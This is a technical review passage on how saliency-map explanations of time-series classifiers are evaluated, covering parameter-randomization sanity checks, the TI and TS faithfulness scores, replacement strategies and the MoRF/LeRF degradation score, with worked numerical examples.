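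They also built tasks in which the correct map is known. In one, they paired small photographs, one from a first group of five classes (such as espresso and banana) and one from a second group (such as baboon and payphone). The label was always the class of the photograph from the first group, which was placed at random within the pair. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. For a pair showing an espresso and a baboon, the trained network's map had positive relevance only on the espresso, while a random network's map had it on both. This was true of both Gradient and Guided Backpropagation, so they see no reason in the sanity check to prefer one method over the other.

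The evidence is a set of example maps compared by eye, and the random network in these comparisons was random in every layer. The result is therefore compatible with the finding of Sixt and colleagues that the Guided Backpropagation map stays the same when only the last layer is random. But it refutes the stronger claim that the method is independent of the model. Chaszczewicz (2023) likewise concludes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that failed checks in general may reflect how a network's architecture suits a particular task, and do not prove that the method is insensitive to the weights.

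Löffler and colleagues knew of this objection and accept that nobody should compare methods on this test alone. They kept the test as one of their six scores because Yona and Greenfeld do not dispute its basic idea, that a map should depend on the model it explains.

That reply is fair, but it does not address Yona and Greenfeld's other suspicion, that a carefully performed test is too weak to distinguish between the existing methods. Löffler and colleagues' use of six classification datasets helps somewhat, because a confound peculiar to one task is less likely to affect all six.

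The confound is probably more serious for some time-series recordings than for others. A heart trace that is flat except for one beat resembles a digit on a blank background. An engine recording in FordB has no blank background, so a random network is less likely to respond mainly to one stretch. One could test this by adapting the photograph pairs, joining an engine recording to a recording of something else in random order and labelling the result by the engine's symptom. A good map of the trained network should assign relevance to the engine half, while a random network's map would probably cover both halves.

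### What the trained lower layers preserve

At every stage of the cascade except the last, some layers near the input still have their trained weights. Binder and colleagues argue that this limits how much a correct map should change. They write the partly randomized network as $g(\phi(X))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower layers and $g$ is the random upper ones. If $\phi$ does not respond to some feature of the input, the whole network cannot respond to it either, whatever the parameters in $g$. Suppose the trained filters remove slow drift from an engine recording. A correct map then gives the drift no relevance before or after randomization, and this agreement raises the SSIM.

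Strong signals tend to survive as well. Suppose a neuron in the first random layer receives one group of inputs $X_L$ with large values and another group $X_S$ with small ones, every large value being at least $K$ times every small value. The new weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero. Given that the large inputs make a positive total contribution, the probability that the small ones contribute at least as much is no more than

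$$P(Z \ge K) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{|X_S|}{|X_L|}}$$

where $Z$ follows a Cauchy distribution with scale $\gamma$. With ten inputs in each group and $K = 5$, this is about 6%. With forty small inputs and ten large ones, it is about 12%. So if a loud stretch of the recording strongly activates the trained filters, it will probably still dominate the output after the layers above have become random, and a correct map should still highlight it.

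The theorem covers a single neuron, so for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on examples. In one, they randomized everything above layer 12 of a VGG-16. The LRP maps still showed the outline of a fish and the contours of the fingers, and a lake surface that had been irrelevant before remained so.

Skip connections preserve even more of the signal because they carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged and add it to the output, so part of the signal avoids the randomized parameters. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained clearly correlated with the originals. The LRP map barely changed, because most of the relevance had passed through the skip connection. The randomization had hardly altered the network's behaviour, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong.

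Löffler and colleagues report that sanity scores differed little between their Temporal Convolutional Network, which has such connections in its residual blocks, and their Fully Convolutional Network. The expected drop in scores from these connections is either small in these networks or hidden by averaging over nine methods.

A conflict between two kinds of test first led Binder and colleagues to this argument. They blurred the 30 image regions with the highest relevance and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did better on this test than Gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but worse on the randomization test. Löffler and colleagues found a similar conflict for time series. Guided GradCAM had low sanity but was above average on one of their faithfulness scores, while Integrated Gradients had high sanity but was below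 average on the same score.

This conflict does not prove that the sanity score is wrong. Most image classifiers rely on outlines, so a method that copies outlines from the photograph could do well when the regions it marks are blurred, even if it used the network very little. Binder and colleagues concede that blurring produces partly implausible images and that altering them in a different way would give different results.

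They accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether randomization affects the map at all, but not as a way to choose between two methods that pass. On this view, a sanity score of -0.2 is no better than one of -0.4, because some of the similarity may be correct and some of the difference may be noise. A map that stays exactly the same when the output layer is random still fails, since that layer determines which features count towards which class.

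The argument also no longer applies at the last stage of the cascade, where no trained layer remains. Anyone who computes the sanity score already has the SSIM value for this stage, the last of the $L$ values, and can report it separately.

### Comparing complexity in place of similarity

The second proposal of Hedström and colleagues, Efficient MPRT, uses only the trained network and the fully randomized one, and it does not compare the two maps point by point. It rests on the expectation that the map of a random network contains less information and therefore looks more disordered. To measure disorder, they sort a map's relevance values into $B$ bins and compute the entropy of the resulting histogram, where $p_b$ is the share of values in bin $b$:

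$$\xi(M) = -\sum_{b=1}^{B} p_b \log p_b$$

The score is the relative increase in entropy:

$$\frac{\xi\big(M_{m_L}^c(X)\big) - \xi\big(M_m^c(X)\big)}{\xi\big(M_m^c(X)\big)}$$

In an invented example with four bins, 90% of the time steps in the trained network's map have almost no relevance, and the other bins contain 5%, 3% and 2%, so the entropy is about 0.43. If the shares after randomization are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is about 1.28 and the score is about 2. A method that returns pure noise has roughly the same entropy before and after randomization, so it scores about 0, whether or not the code resets the seed. A score of 0 is poor in this version, which therefore fixes the worst flaw of the original.

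The histogram doesn't record where the values are. If randomization moves all the relevance from steps 210 to 260 to steps 400 to 450 without changing the values, the score is 0, although the map now points to a different part of the recording. This is a serious limitation for time series, since people usually want a map to find out when something happened. A change in entropy is also only indirect evidence that the method uses the parameters.

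Hedström and colleagues scored ten methods and a random map on four combinations of network and image dataset. No method was best on all four. Guided Backpropagation ranked above Gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues had found. The random map consistently ranked lower than it had under the original test, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or LRP with the epsilon rule scored slightly below it. All ten methods passed the yes-or-no check because their maps changed to some degree under randomization.

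They also measured how reliable the three versions of the test are. A reliable test should give nearly the same scores and rankings after a slight disturbance of the inputs or parameters, and clearly different ones after a severe disturbance. They combined these requirements into a score between 0 and 1 and computed it for four groups of saliency methods in each of the four settings. Of the two new versions, Efficient MPRT came first in nine of the sixteen cases and Smooth MPRT in the other seven.

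The margins varied a lot. In its best case, Efficient MPRT scored 0.74 and the original 0.60, but in another case the three versions scored 0.651, 0.649 and 0.650. None scored above 0.74 in any setting. This kind of reliability mostly means consistency, and a test can be consistent without accounting for where the relevance falls.

### Measure, sign, scale and seed

The same maps can pass or fail a sanity check depending on the similarity measure. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the cascade on an Inception network and compared its Integrated Gradients maps by SSIM and by Spearman rank correlation. The rank correlation fell to about zero as soon as the last layer was randomized and stayed there, while SSIM remained substantial. A researcher who used only the correlation would have concluded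 that Integrated Gradients depends strongly on the parameters, which the SSIM scores give reason to doubt.

They traced much of the remaining similarity to the factor $x_t^i - \hat{x}_t^i$ in the formula for Integrated Gradients, which does not depend on the network. Removing this factor almost halved SSIM. They recommend computing maps with and without it to see how much of the structure comes from the input. For time series, this comparison would take little compute and would help check whether a map depends on the network or just on the waveform.

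Kokhlikyan and colleagues got a different result on text. They trained BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and the Integrated Gradients maps became dissimilar after randomization even with the factor included. They attribute this to how relevance is combined for each word. A word enters the network as a long list of numbers, and adding up the relevances of these numbers to get one value per word makes positive and negative relevances largely cancel. Adding up relevance over the channels of a multivariate series may cause the same cancellation and so improve the sanity score.

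The contrast between images and text is also a reason not to apply the numbers directly to time series. Yona and Greenfeld, Binder and colleagues, and Hedström and colleagues all experimented on images.

Taking absolute values before comparing the maps can also change the result of the sanity check, as it did for Integrated Gradients in the experiments of Adebayo and colleagues. Suppose the relevances in a window are (4, -3, 2, -1) and become (4, 3, -2, -1) after randomization. The SSIM of the signed values is about 0.06, but the absolute values are identical, so their SSIM is 1. If a method uses negative relevance to mark evidence against the class, the comparison should keep the signs.

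The way of scaling the maps matters too. Dividing each map by its largest absolute value, as Adebayo and colleagues did, makes the result depend on a single point. Suppose randomization leaves a 500-step map unchanged, with a maximum of 1, except for one new spike of height 10. Dividing by the maximum shrinks the rest of the map tenfold, and SSIM away from the spike drops to about 0.04. Binder and colleagues divide by the root mean square instead:

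$$\frac{M}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{HT}\sum_{i,t} (r_t^i)^2}}$$

If the root mean square of the original map is 0.4, the spike raises it to only about 0.6, and SSIM away from the spike is about 0.85. This scaling also keeps zero at zero, so a point that did not contribute still has a relevance of zero.

Finally, every cascade is one random draw of the parameters. Kokhlikyan and colleagues repeated the randomization ten times for each layer and plotted the spread. The rank correlations varied more between draws for text than for images, although the median for text was still close to zero. Repeating the whole cascade with several seeds averages out an unusual draw, but using a larger dataset does not, because the sanity score averages over recordings that all pass through the same random networks.

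The draw of random weights can also affect how accurately the software computes the maps. Kokhlikyan and colleagues observed that randomization made the Inception network's output less smooth, which made the gradients noisier and the integral in Integrated Gradients harder to approximate. Their infidelity measure, a generalization of the completeness check, rose from about 3 to over 12 million partway through the cascade. Some of that rise may reflect larger outputs from the random network. But a badly approximated integral adds error to the map, which lowers SSIM as any other noise would. Before accepting a high sanity score for Integrated Gradients, one should therefore check completeness on the randomized networks too, and use more integration steps if it fails.

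## The faithfulness scores: perturbing the inputs a map ranks highest

Faithfulness scores test a map by changing the input while keeping the network fixed. Researchers first did this with images, in a procedure called pixel flipping. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes a version that ranks the pixels by relevance and then overwrites them one at a time with values such as zeros or random numbers, starting with the most relevant. If the map is faithful, the network's output for the class should fall quickly.

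Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the procedure from single pixels to small regions. They overwrote the 100 highest-ranked regions of each photograph, about 16% of its area, with random values, and averaged the fall in the network's output over all the steps. As a baseline, they overwrote regions in random order. On one of their three image collections, gradient maps did worse than the random order.

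Löffler and colleagues define two faithfulness scores for time series, Temporal Importance (TI) and Temporal Sub-sequences (TS). They credit TI to *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), but the score in that paper is different. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola removed features from an input, measured how far the probability of the predicted class dropped, and calculated the correlation between these drops and the features' relevances. For example, if three features have relevances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and removing them lowers the probability by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 respectively, the correlation is 1. If the drops come in the opposite order, it is about -0.97.

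TI is the area under a curve, so it is much closer to pixel flipping than to this correlation. The correlation depends on the sizes of the relevances, while TI depends only on their order. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola could also remove features more easily, because their networks multiply each feature by a coefficient and add up the results. Setting a coefficient to zero removes its feature exactly. In an ordinary network, one has to replace the feature with another value, which can affect the score.

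### Temporal Importance

To compute TI for a series $X$ and a class $c$:

1. Rank all the points of the series, across channels and time steps, by their relevance in $M^c(X)$.
2. Replace the highest-ranked point with the dataset's mean for that channel and time step.
3. Record the probability that the network now gives to class $c$.
4. Replace the next point as well, record the probability again, and continue until $K$ points have new values. Löffler and colleagues replace 20% of the values, so $K = 100$ for a FordB recording.
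5. Average the recorded probabilities, including the one for the unchanged series. Average again over the dataset and change the sign.

$$S_{\text{TI}} = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{X \in D} \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} m^c(X'_k)$$

Here $X'_k$ is the series after $k$ replacements, and $X'_0$ is the original. A score near 0 means that the probability fell close to 0 after a few replacements, while a score near -1 means that it stayed close to 1 throughout.

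The score also depends on how confident the network was initially. If a map marks only points that the network ignores, its TI is -0.99 when the network starts at 0.99 but -0.6 when it starts at 0.6. The measure of Samek and colleagues avoids this by subtracting each later output from the original one. Applied to probabilities, it equals TI plus the average original probability. The two measures therefore rank saliency methods in the same order for a single network and dataset. However, a difference in TI between two networks may reflect only a difference in confidence.

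Ranking by relevance also requires deciding how to treat signs. If a measurement of -1.5 has a gradient of -2, replacing it with 0 lowers the class score by about 3. The measurement therefore supports the class, but its negative gradient puts it near the bottom of a signed ranking. Samek and colleagues ranked their gradient maps by size, ignoring the sign. The definition of TI requires only that the points with the highest relevance come first, so anyone who reports a TI score for Gradient should state which ranking they used.

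### Temporal Sub-sequences

Neighbouring measurements in a time series are often similar, so a network may be able to do without any single one of them. TS therefore replaces a connected stretch. One finds the point with the highest relevance, replaces a stretch of fixed length centred on it with the dataset's means for those time steps, and measures how far the class probability drops:

$$S_{\text{TS}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{X \in D} \big(m^c(X) - m^c(X')\big)$$

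where $X'$ is the series with the stretch replaced. The score lies between -1 and 1, and it is negative if the replacement makes the network more confident in the class.

TS goes back to *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series* by Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019). They selected every time step whose relevance exceeded a threshold, such as the 90th percentile of the map, and changed the series at those steps in one of four ways. Two procedures change single points, setting each to zero or to its "inverse" (the maximum minus the original value). The other two change a stretch that begins at each selected step. "Swap" reverses the order of its values, and "mean" replaces them all with their average.

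They then made the same number of changes at random positions. If a map is correct, changes at its relevant steps should lower the network's accuracy more than changes at random steps. They tested this on ten datasets, including FordA and FordB, with a small convolutional network, a recurrent network and, where available, a larger network from the literature on the dataset. These are the average relative changes in accuracy for the convolutional network:

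| Map | Zero | Inverse | Swap | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Random positions | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The inverse procedure did as much damage at random positions as at the steps marked by Gradient or DeepLIFT, so it could not distinguish these maps from chance. The mean procedure did much less damage at random positions, and every method scored above the baseline, LIME only narrowly. The random row therefore shows that Gradient's 0.45 under the inverse procedure is not better evidence than its 0.34 under the mean procedure.

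The ranking of methods changed with the network. Under the mean procedure, DeepLIFT scored 0.00 on the recurrent network, compared with 0.03 for random positions, but 0.35 on the larger networks. SHAP scored clearly above random on all three types of network, so Schlegel and colleagues call it robust, though they describe the experiments as preliminary. The figures are averages over ten very different datasets, reported without a measure of spread. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because it doesn't change if the probability of the predicted class drops from 0.95 to 0.55 and the prediction stays the same.

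Most of the same group later published a plan for a larger study, *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (Schlegel, Keim and colleagues, 2020). The plan adds two random baselines, one that changes ten percent more points than the map selects and one that changes ten percent fewer. These would help show whether a method beats chance because it picks better points or just because of how many it picks.

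Unlike the 2019 procedure, TS replaces only the stretch around the single most relevant point, and it uses the mean of the whole dataset at each time step instead of the stretch's own mean. It also measures probability, which reflects small changes that accuracy does not. But its formula does not include the comparison with random positions, so one has to compute that separately.

### One series scored both ways

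Take an invented series with one channel and ten time steps:

$$(0.3,\ -0.2,\ 0.4,\ 1.2,\ 2.0,\ 0.8,\ -2.5,\ 0.1,\ 2.2,\ -0.3)$$

The dataset's mean is 0 at every step. The network adds the values at steps 4, 5 and 6 and subtracts 2 to get a score $s$. It then gives the class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is the softmax for two classes when the other class has a score of 0. For this series, $s = 2$ and the probability is 0.881.

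The good map gives steps 4, 5 and 6 relevances of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.8, and every other step 0. The poor map gives each step the absolute value of its measurement as relevance, so step 7 ranks first and step 9 second. We replace 20% of the values, which is two steps, for TI and three consecutive steps for TS.

| | Good map | Poor map | Average random map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
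| After one replacement | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.812 |
| After two replacements | 0.231 | 0.881 | 0.739 |
| **TI** | **-0.537** | **-0.881** | **-0.811** |
| **TS** | **0.762** | **0.112** | **0.228** |

With the good map, replacing step 5 brings $s$ down to 0, and replacing step 4 as well brings it to -1.2. With the poor map, replacing steps 7 and 9 leaves $s$ unchanged because the network doesn't use them. The poor map scores below the average random map on TI because a random ranking sometimes selects a step that the network uses.

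For TS, the good map's stretch covers all the steps the network uses, and the probability drops to 0.119. The poor map's stretch runs from step 6 to step 8 and happens to include one of those steps, so its score is above zero even though the network ignores step 7, the centre of the stretch. On real data, TS will also give a score above zero to a map whose peak is slightly off.

### The divisor and the reported values

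The TI formula above differs slightly from the one Löffler and colleagues print. Their sum also has $K+1$ terms, from the unchanged series to the last replacement, but they divide it by $K$. In the example this would give the good map -0.806 and the poor map -1.321, and the second score would require an average probability greater than 1. The trapezoidal rule, a common way to compute an area under a curve, also divides by $K$, but it gives the first and last terms half weight, so the good map would score -0.528.

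The printed formula makes scores only 1% too large with 100 replacements, but 20% too large for a series of 25 steps, which has only five replacements. Between datasets with series of different lengths, some of the difference in TI will therefore come from the divisor.

The TI formula has a minus sign in front of probabilities, so it can only give values of 0 or less, but Löffler and colleagues report a TI of 0.57 for a map of random relevances on FordB. The article does not explain any rescaling. If they added 1 to the score, the average probability during the replacements was 0.43. If they subtracted the remaining probabilities from the original one, 0.57 is the average drop in probability. If they rescaled the scores so that the worst map gets 0 and the best gets 1, 0.57 is only the random map's position between them.

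The maps would rank the same under all of these, as long as a higher score is still better. But readers can't tell from the number alone how much random replacements hurt the network. Anyone comparing their own TI scores with the 0.57 should first look up the conversion in the published code, or recompute the random baseline on their own network.

### Clustered and scattered features

In the example, the steps that the network uses are next to each other, which suits TS. Suppose instead that the network adds up steps 2, 5 and 9, with values 1.2, 2.0 and 0.8, and that the map again marks them correctly. TI is still -0.537, because it depends only on the effect of changing the ranked points. TS now replaces steps 4 to 6, which removes only the contribution of step 5. The probability falls to 0.5, and the TS score drops from 0.762 to 0.381, although the map is just as accurate.

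TS is also a narrow test because it uses only the location of the map's highest value. Two maps of a FordB recording that peak at step 230 get the same TS score even if they differ at the other 499 steps. TI uses more of the map, but with 20% replaced, it doesn't test the order of the remaining 80%.

Löffler and colleagues warn that a faithfulness score implicitly favours saliency methods that fit the way it is computed, and that TS favours sub-sequences. They recommend TS when connected patterns are essential to the task, and TI when they are not essential or the user is unsure.

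TI may not be as neutral as this advice suggests. It replaces a connected block when a map is smooth, because the highest values are next to each other. In a noisy map the highest values are scattered, so most of the replaced points still have their original neighbours. A convolutional filter that covers seven steps then receives six of its original values, and the network's output may hardly change, even if the scattered points lie in the right region. This could favour GradCAM, whose maps are coarse, over Gradient. One could check this by smoothing the Gradient map before ranking its points and seeing whether TI improves.

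The values of TI and TS are not comparable, because TI averages the probability that remains as up to a fifth of the series is removed, while TS is the drop after a single stretch is removed. Löffler and colleagues observe that methods generally score higher on TI than on TS, and conclude that the methods find individual features well but fail to capture longer dependencies. That conclusion does not follow from the scores alone, since removing a longer stretch would probably raise TS without any change in the maps.

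### When the network has a backup

A correct map can also score badly because the network has more than one source of evidence. Suppose the same pattern occurs at step 3 and at step 8 of a ten-step series, each time with the value 1, and the network needs to find it only once:

$$s = 4\max(x_3, x_8) - 2$$

The original probability is again 0.881. Since the two copies play identical roles, a correct map gives them equal relevance and gives the other steps none. If we replace step 3 with 0, the maximum is still 1 and the probability doesn't change. It falls to 0.119 only when we replace step 8 as well.

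TI for this map is -0.627. If the network used only step 3, a correct map would score -0.373, because the probability would fall after the first replacement. So the backup copy makes the score much worse, even though each map is correct for its network.

The effect on TS is more severe. Replacing steps 2 to 4 leaves the copy at step 8 intact, so the drop is zero. A map that marked step 6, which the network ignores, would get the same score. Removing the steps one at a time also makes every drop zero, so the correlation of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola is undefined.

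Löffler and colleagues acknowledge that one sample may contain several crucial sub-sequences. This is common. A heart trace may contain ten similar beats, and replacing 20% of the trace removes at most about two. If the symptom in a FordB recording appears as a frequency that runs through all 500 steps, replacing any 50 or 100 steps leaves most of the evidence.

Samek and colleagues saw something similar in images, where saliency methods beat the random order by much less on two collections of cluttered scenes than on a collection of object photographs. They explain that cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere. A small lead over the random order can therefore come from the data rather than from a fault in the maps.

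A plot of the probability after each replacement is more informative than the average alone. In the two-copy example, the curve is flat and then drops steeply, which suggests a backup. A curve that stays flat up to 20% is harder to interpret, because the map may mark the wrong points or there may be more copies than the replacements have reached. Continuing beyond 20% can help show which is true, but the series then looks less and less like the training data.

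Redundancy in the data can also make it unclear which map is correct. Suppose two sensors always record the same values and the network reads only sensor A. Replacing sensor B's values has no effect, so a map that marks only A scores better on TI and TS. The version of Shapley values that replaces absent features with reference values also gives credit only to A.

Another version of Shapley values averages the prediction over all inputs that match the known features. Anyone who knows B's values also knows A's, so this version divides the relevance equally between the sensors. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, cites a theorem by Janzing and colleagues that the two versions can differ by an arbitrary factor when features are perfectly correlated. A alone is the right answer if the question is which sensor the network uses. An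 engineer who wants to know which sensors carry the information might prefer the equal split, but both faithfulness scores would penalize that map.

### Inequivalent definitions of faithfulness

TI and TS are two of many ways to measure faithfulness, which Sarpong and Commey note researchers have defined "in several inequivalent ways". Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction when one removes the features with the highest relevance, and a large drop is good. Sufficiency is the drop when one keeps only those features, and a small drop is good. Infidelity compares the change in the prediction that the map implies for a random perturbation with the change that actually occurs, and averages the squared difference.

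The formula for infidelity is

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(\sum_{i,t} I_t^i\, r_t^i - \big(P^c(X) - P^c(X - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

where $I$ is an array of random changes to the series. A low value is good. TS is comprehensiveness for one stretch around one point, and TI resembles an average of comprehensiveness over many numbers of removed points.

These measures can disagree about the same map. In the two-copy network, suppose map A gives each copy a relevance of 2, while map B gives step 3 a relevance of 4 and step 8 a relevance of 0. When we remove the two highest-ranked steps, map A has a comprehensiveness of 0.762. Map B's second-ranked step must be one of the steps with zero relevance, and unless it is step 8, map B's comprehensiveness is 0.

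Sufficiency does not distinguish the maps. If we keep only the two highest-ranked steps of either map, at least one copy of the pattern remains and the probability stays at 0.881. So map B correctly shows that step 3 is enough for the prediction, but it doesn't show that step 8 would be enough too.

Infidelity depends on the choice of perturbations. Suppose the perturbation removes one of the two copies, each with equal probability. The class score never changes, but map A implies a change of 2, so its infidelity is 4. Map B implies a change of 4 half the time, so its infidelity is 8. An all-zero map gets 0, the best possible score. If the perturbation instead removes both copies at once, the class score falls by 4. Maps A and B both imply this change, so they get 0, while the all-zero map gets 16.

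Infidelity also depends on the size of the relevances. Multiplying a map by ten leaves TI, TS, comprehensiveness and sufficiency unchanged, because the ranking is the same, but it can greatly increase infidelity. Infidelity is therefore a poor choice for GradCAM unless one rescales the maps first, because GradCAM's values are not meant to add up to a change in the class score.

Faithfulness Correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2020, is closer to the original idea of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola. *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, defines it as the correlation between the total relevance of a set of perturbed pixels and the resulting change in the prediction. The guide uses it alongside a score based on a perturbation curve. Some of the perturbed sets will contain both copies of a redundant pattern, so Faithfulness Correlation can detect the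 second copy, which removing single points would miss.

Sarpong and Commey also count completeness as a measure of faithfulness, although Integrated Gradients passes that test by construction. They cite Tomsett and colleagues, who showed that several popular faithfulness measures correlate only weakly, and that the method ranked highest by one measure is often ranked lowest by another. They conclude that researchers should use several measures and report where these disagree. TI and TS disagree in experiments by Löffler and colleagues, where GradCAM and Guided GradCAM did best on TI but scored comparatively low on TS.

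## How replacement values, perturbation order and class change the faithfulness score

Both faithfulness scores replace measurements in a series and record how the prediction changes. The prediction can fall because the replacement removed information that the network used, which is what the scores should measure. It can also fall because the altered series is unlike anything in the training data. The network's output for such an off-distribution series may have little to do with how relevant the replaced points were.

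Suppose three neighbouring measurements on a slow wave are 2.0, 2.1 and 1.9, and a map ranks the middle one first. Replacing it with 0 creates a spike that no real recording contains. A filter that detects sudden changes by doubling the middle value and subtracting its two neighbours gives 0.3 for the original values and -3.9 for the altered ones. If later layers depend on this filter, the prediction may change greatly even though the measurement itself mattered little.

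*A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes an extreme case from its first time-series experiments, in which the probability of the predicted class fell from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, whether or not the changed points were relevant. Images have the same problem. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) reports that distribution shifts make rankings of saliency methods less reliable.

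### When the replacement value is evidence for a class

Zero is not necessarily a neutral replacement value, even in the datasets of the UCR archive (a public collection that includes FordA and FordB), where values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A two-class classifier has no output for "no information", so it has to assign a flat line at zero to one of the classes, and it may do so with high confidence.

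This example uses an invented network that separates loud recordings from quiet ones. It adds the absolute values of four measurements and subtracts 3 to get a score $s$, and the probability of "loud" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The loud recording (2.5, -0.4, 1.5, -0.6) has $s = 2$ and the quiet recording (0.5, -0.1, 0.3, 0.1) has $s = -2$, so the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.881 in both cases.

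In the loud recording, replacing the two largest measurements with zero lowers this probability to 0.119. In the quiet recording, replacing any two measurements with zero raises it to between 0.900 and 0.943, because low values are the network's evidence for "quiet". No map of the quiet recording can therefore do well on this test, however accurate it is. Replacing any two of its measurements with 2 instead lowers the probability to between 0.14 and 0.23, so every map looks faithful. TI and TS replace measurements with the dataset's mean, which is usually close to zero in normalized data, so they can fail in the same way as replacement with zero.

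### Sixteen replacement strategies

Schlegel and Keim (2023), in *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI*, compared 16 replacement strategies. Nine replace single points, for example with zero, a mean, the largest value in the dataset or a value outside the range of the data. The other seven replace stretches a tenth as long as the series. Schlegel and Keim started with the 1% of points with the highest relevance and continued one percentile at a time until the predicted class changed or they had reached the top 75%.

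They did this for seven saliency methods on FordA, FordB and ElectricDevices, a dataset with seven classes and 96 steps per series. One of the methods is Occlusion, which covers part of the input and takes the change in the output as the relevance of that part. The share of recordings that flipped depended heavily on the combination of method and strategy:

| Dataset | Recordings | Lowest share flipped | Highest share flipped |
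|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 3,601 | 40% (Occlusion, stretches of too-high values) | 58% (a gradient method, stretches of too-low values) |
| FordB | 3,636 | 13% (Occlusion, stretches of too-high values) | 95% (Kernel SHAP, stretches of zeros) |
| ElectricDevices | 8,926 | 42% (Occlusion, stretches of too-high values) | 99.8% (Kernel SHAP, the dataset's maximum) |

*Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as finding that, for most datasets, the predicted label changed for at most 60% of samples under any strategy. The published counts support this only for FordA.

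When Schlegel and Keim replaced single points in FordA recordings, the choice of map barely affected how many predictions flipped. In all 54 combinations of nine replacement strategies and six methods (all but Occlusion), between 1,743 and 1,746 recordings flipped, about 48%. The six methods are unlikely to have produced equally good maps. The share that flipped is close to the smaller class's share of the training recordings, which Baer and colleagues give as 48.7%. The network probably assigns almost every heavily altered recording to the larger class, so recordings of the smaller class flip whichever map guides the replacement, and the others keep their prediction.

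FordB has the same pattern. In 49 of the 54 combinations, exactly 1,777 recordings (48.9%) flipped, and the smaller class contains 48.8% of the recordings. Schlegel and Keim suspect that their FordB network learned a range of values for one class and assigns everything else to the other, more like an outlier detector than a classifier. This would explain why replacing points with the dataset's maximum flipped as many recordings as replacing them with its minimum.

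A high share of flips doesn't necessarily mean that a saliency map is good. When zeros replaced stretches of the FordB recordings, 95% of the recordings flipped, but many did so only after a lot of replacements, which Schlegel and Keim call an unwanted pattern. They compare the too-low replacement values on FordA to an adversarial attack, an input designed to fool the network.

The best method also changed with the replacement strategy. On FordA, Occlusion flipped the most recordings of all seven methods when the replacement was zero (2,029) and the fewest when it was the dataset's maximum (1,624). Schlegel and Keim therefore advise using several strategies. Their tables include no random map, so we can't tell which of these counts beat chance. Šimić and colleagues add that a test which replaces only the most relevant points cannot separate the effect of losing information from the effect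 of a distribution shift. They also object that the networks were simple and overfitted. The FordB network classified 99% of the training recordings correctly but only 70% of the test recordings, and the flips come from the training recordings. Schlegel and Keim chose such networks deliberately, because overfitting makes shortcuts easier to find.

### Comparing two orders of replacement

Running the replacement twice can separate the two effects. One run starts with the most relevant points (MoRF) and the other with the least relevant (LeRF). If the replacement value disrupts the network's prediction, the probability should fall in both runs. If the map is right, the probability should fall much faster in the MoRF run.

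The degradation score (DS) is the average gap between the two probability curves. Schulz and colleagues introduced it for images, and *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) credits Šimić's group with its first use on time series. For one series and $K$ replacements,

$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(m^c(X_k^{\text{LeRF}}) - m^c(X_k^{\text{MoRF}})\big)$$

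where $X_k^{\text{LeRF}}$ and $X_k^{\text{MoRF}}$ are the series after $k$ replacements in each order. The score ranges from -1 to 1. A negative score means that the points the map ranks lowest matter more than those it ranks highest.

To compute DS for the loud and quiet recordings, we need a correct map for each. The network's score adds up four absolute values and subtracts 3, so we can charge each step an equal share of the 3. The relevance for "loud" is then $|x_t| - 0.75$, and the relevance for "quiet" is $0.75 - |x_t|$. With two replacements by zero in each order, the probabilities of the correct class are:

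| | Loud recording | Quiet recording |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| MoRF, one replacement | 0.378 | 0.891 |
| MoRF, two replacements | 0.119 | 0.900 |
| LeRF, one replacement | 0.832 | 0.924 |
| LeRF, two replacements | 0.731 | 0.943 |
| **DS** | **0.533** | **0.038** |

Both maps are correct, but the map of the quiet recording scores close to zero because the replacement value supports its class.

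A random map also has an average DS of zero, for any network and any replacement value. Reversing a random order gives another random order, so the expected probability after $k$ replacements is the same in both runs. TI has no such fixed reference point. A random map's DS can still be far from zero on one recording, so the average has to cover many recordings. For example, a random map that ranked the steps of the loud recording in exactly the wrong order would have a DS of -0.533.

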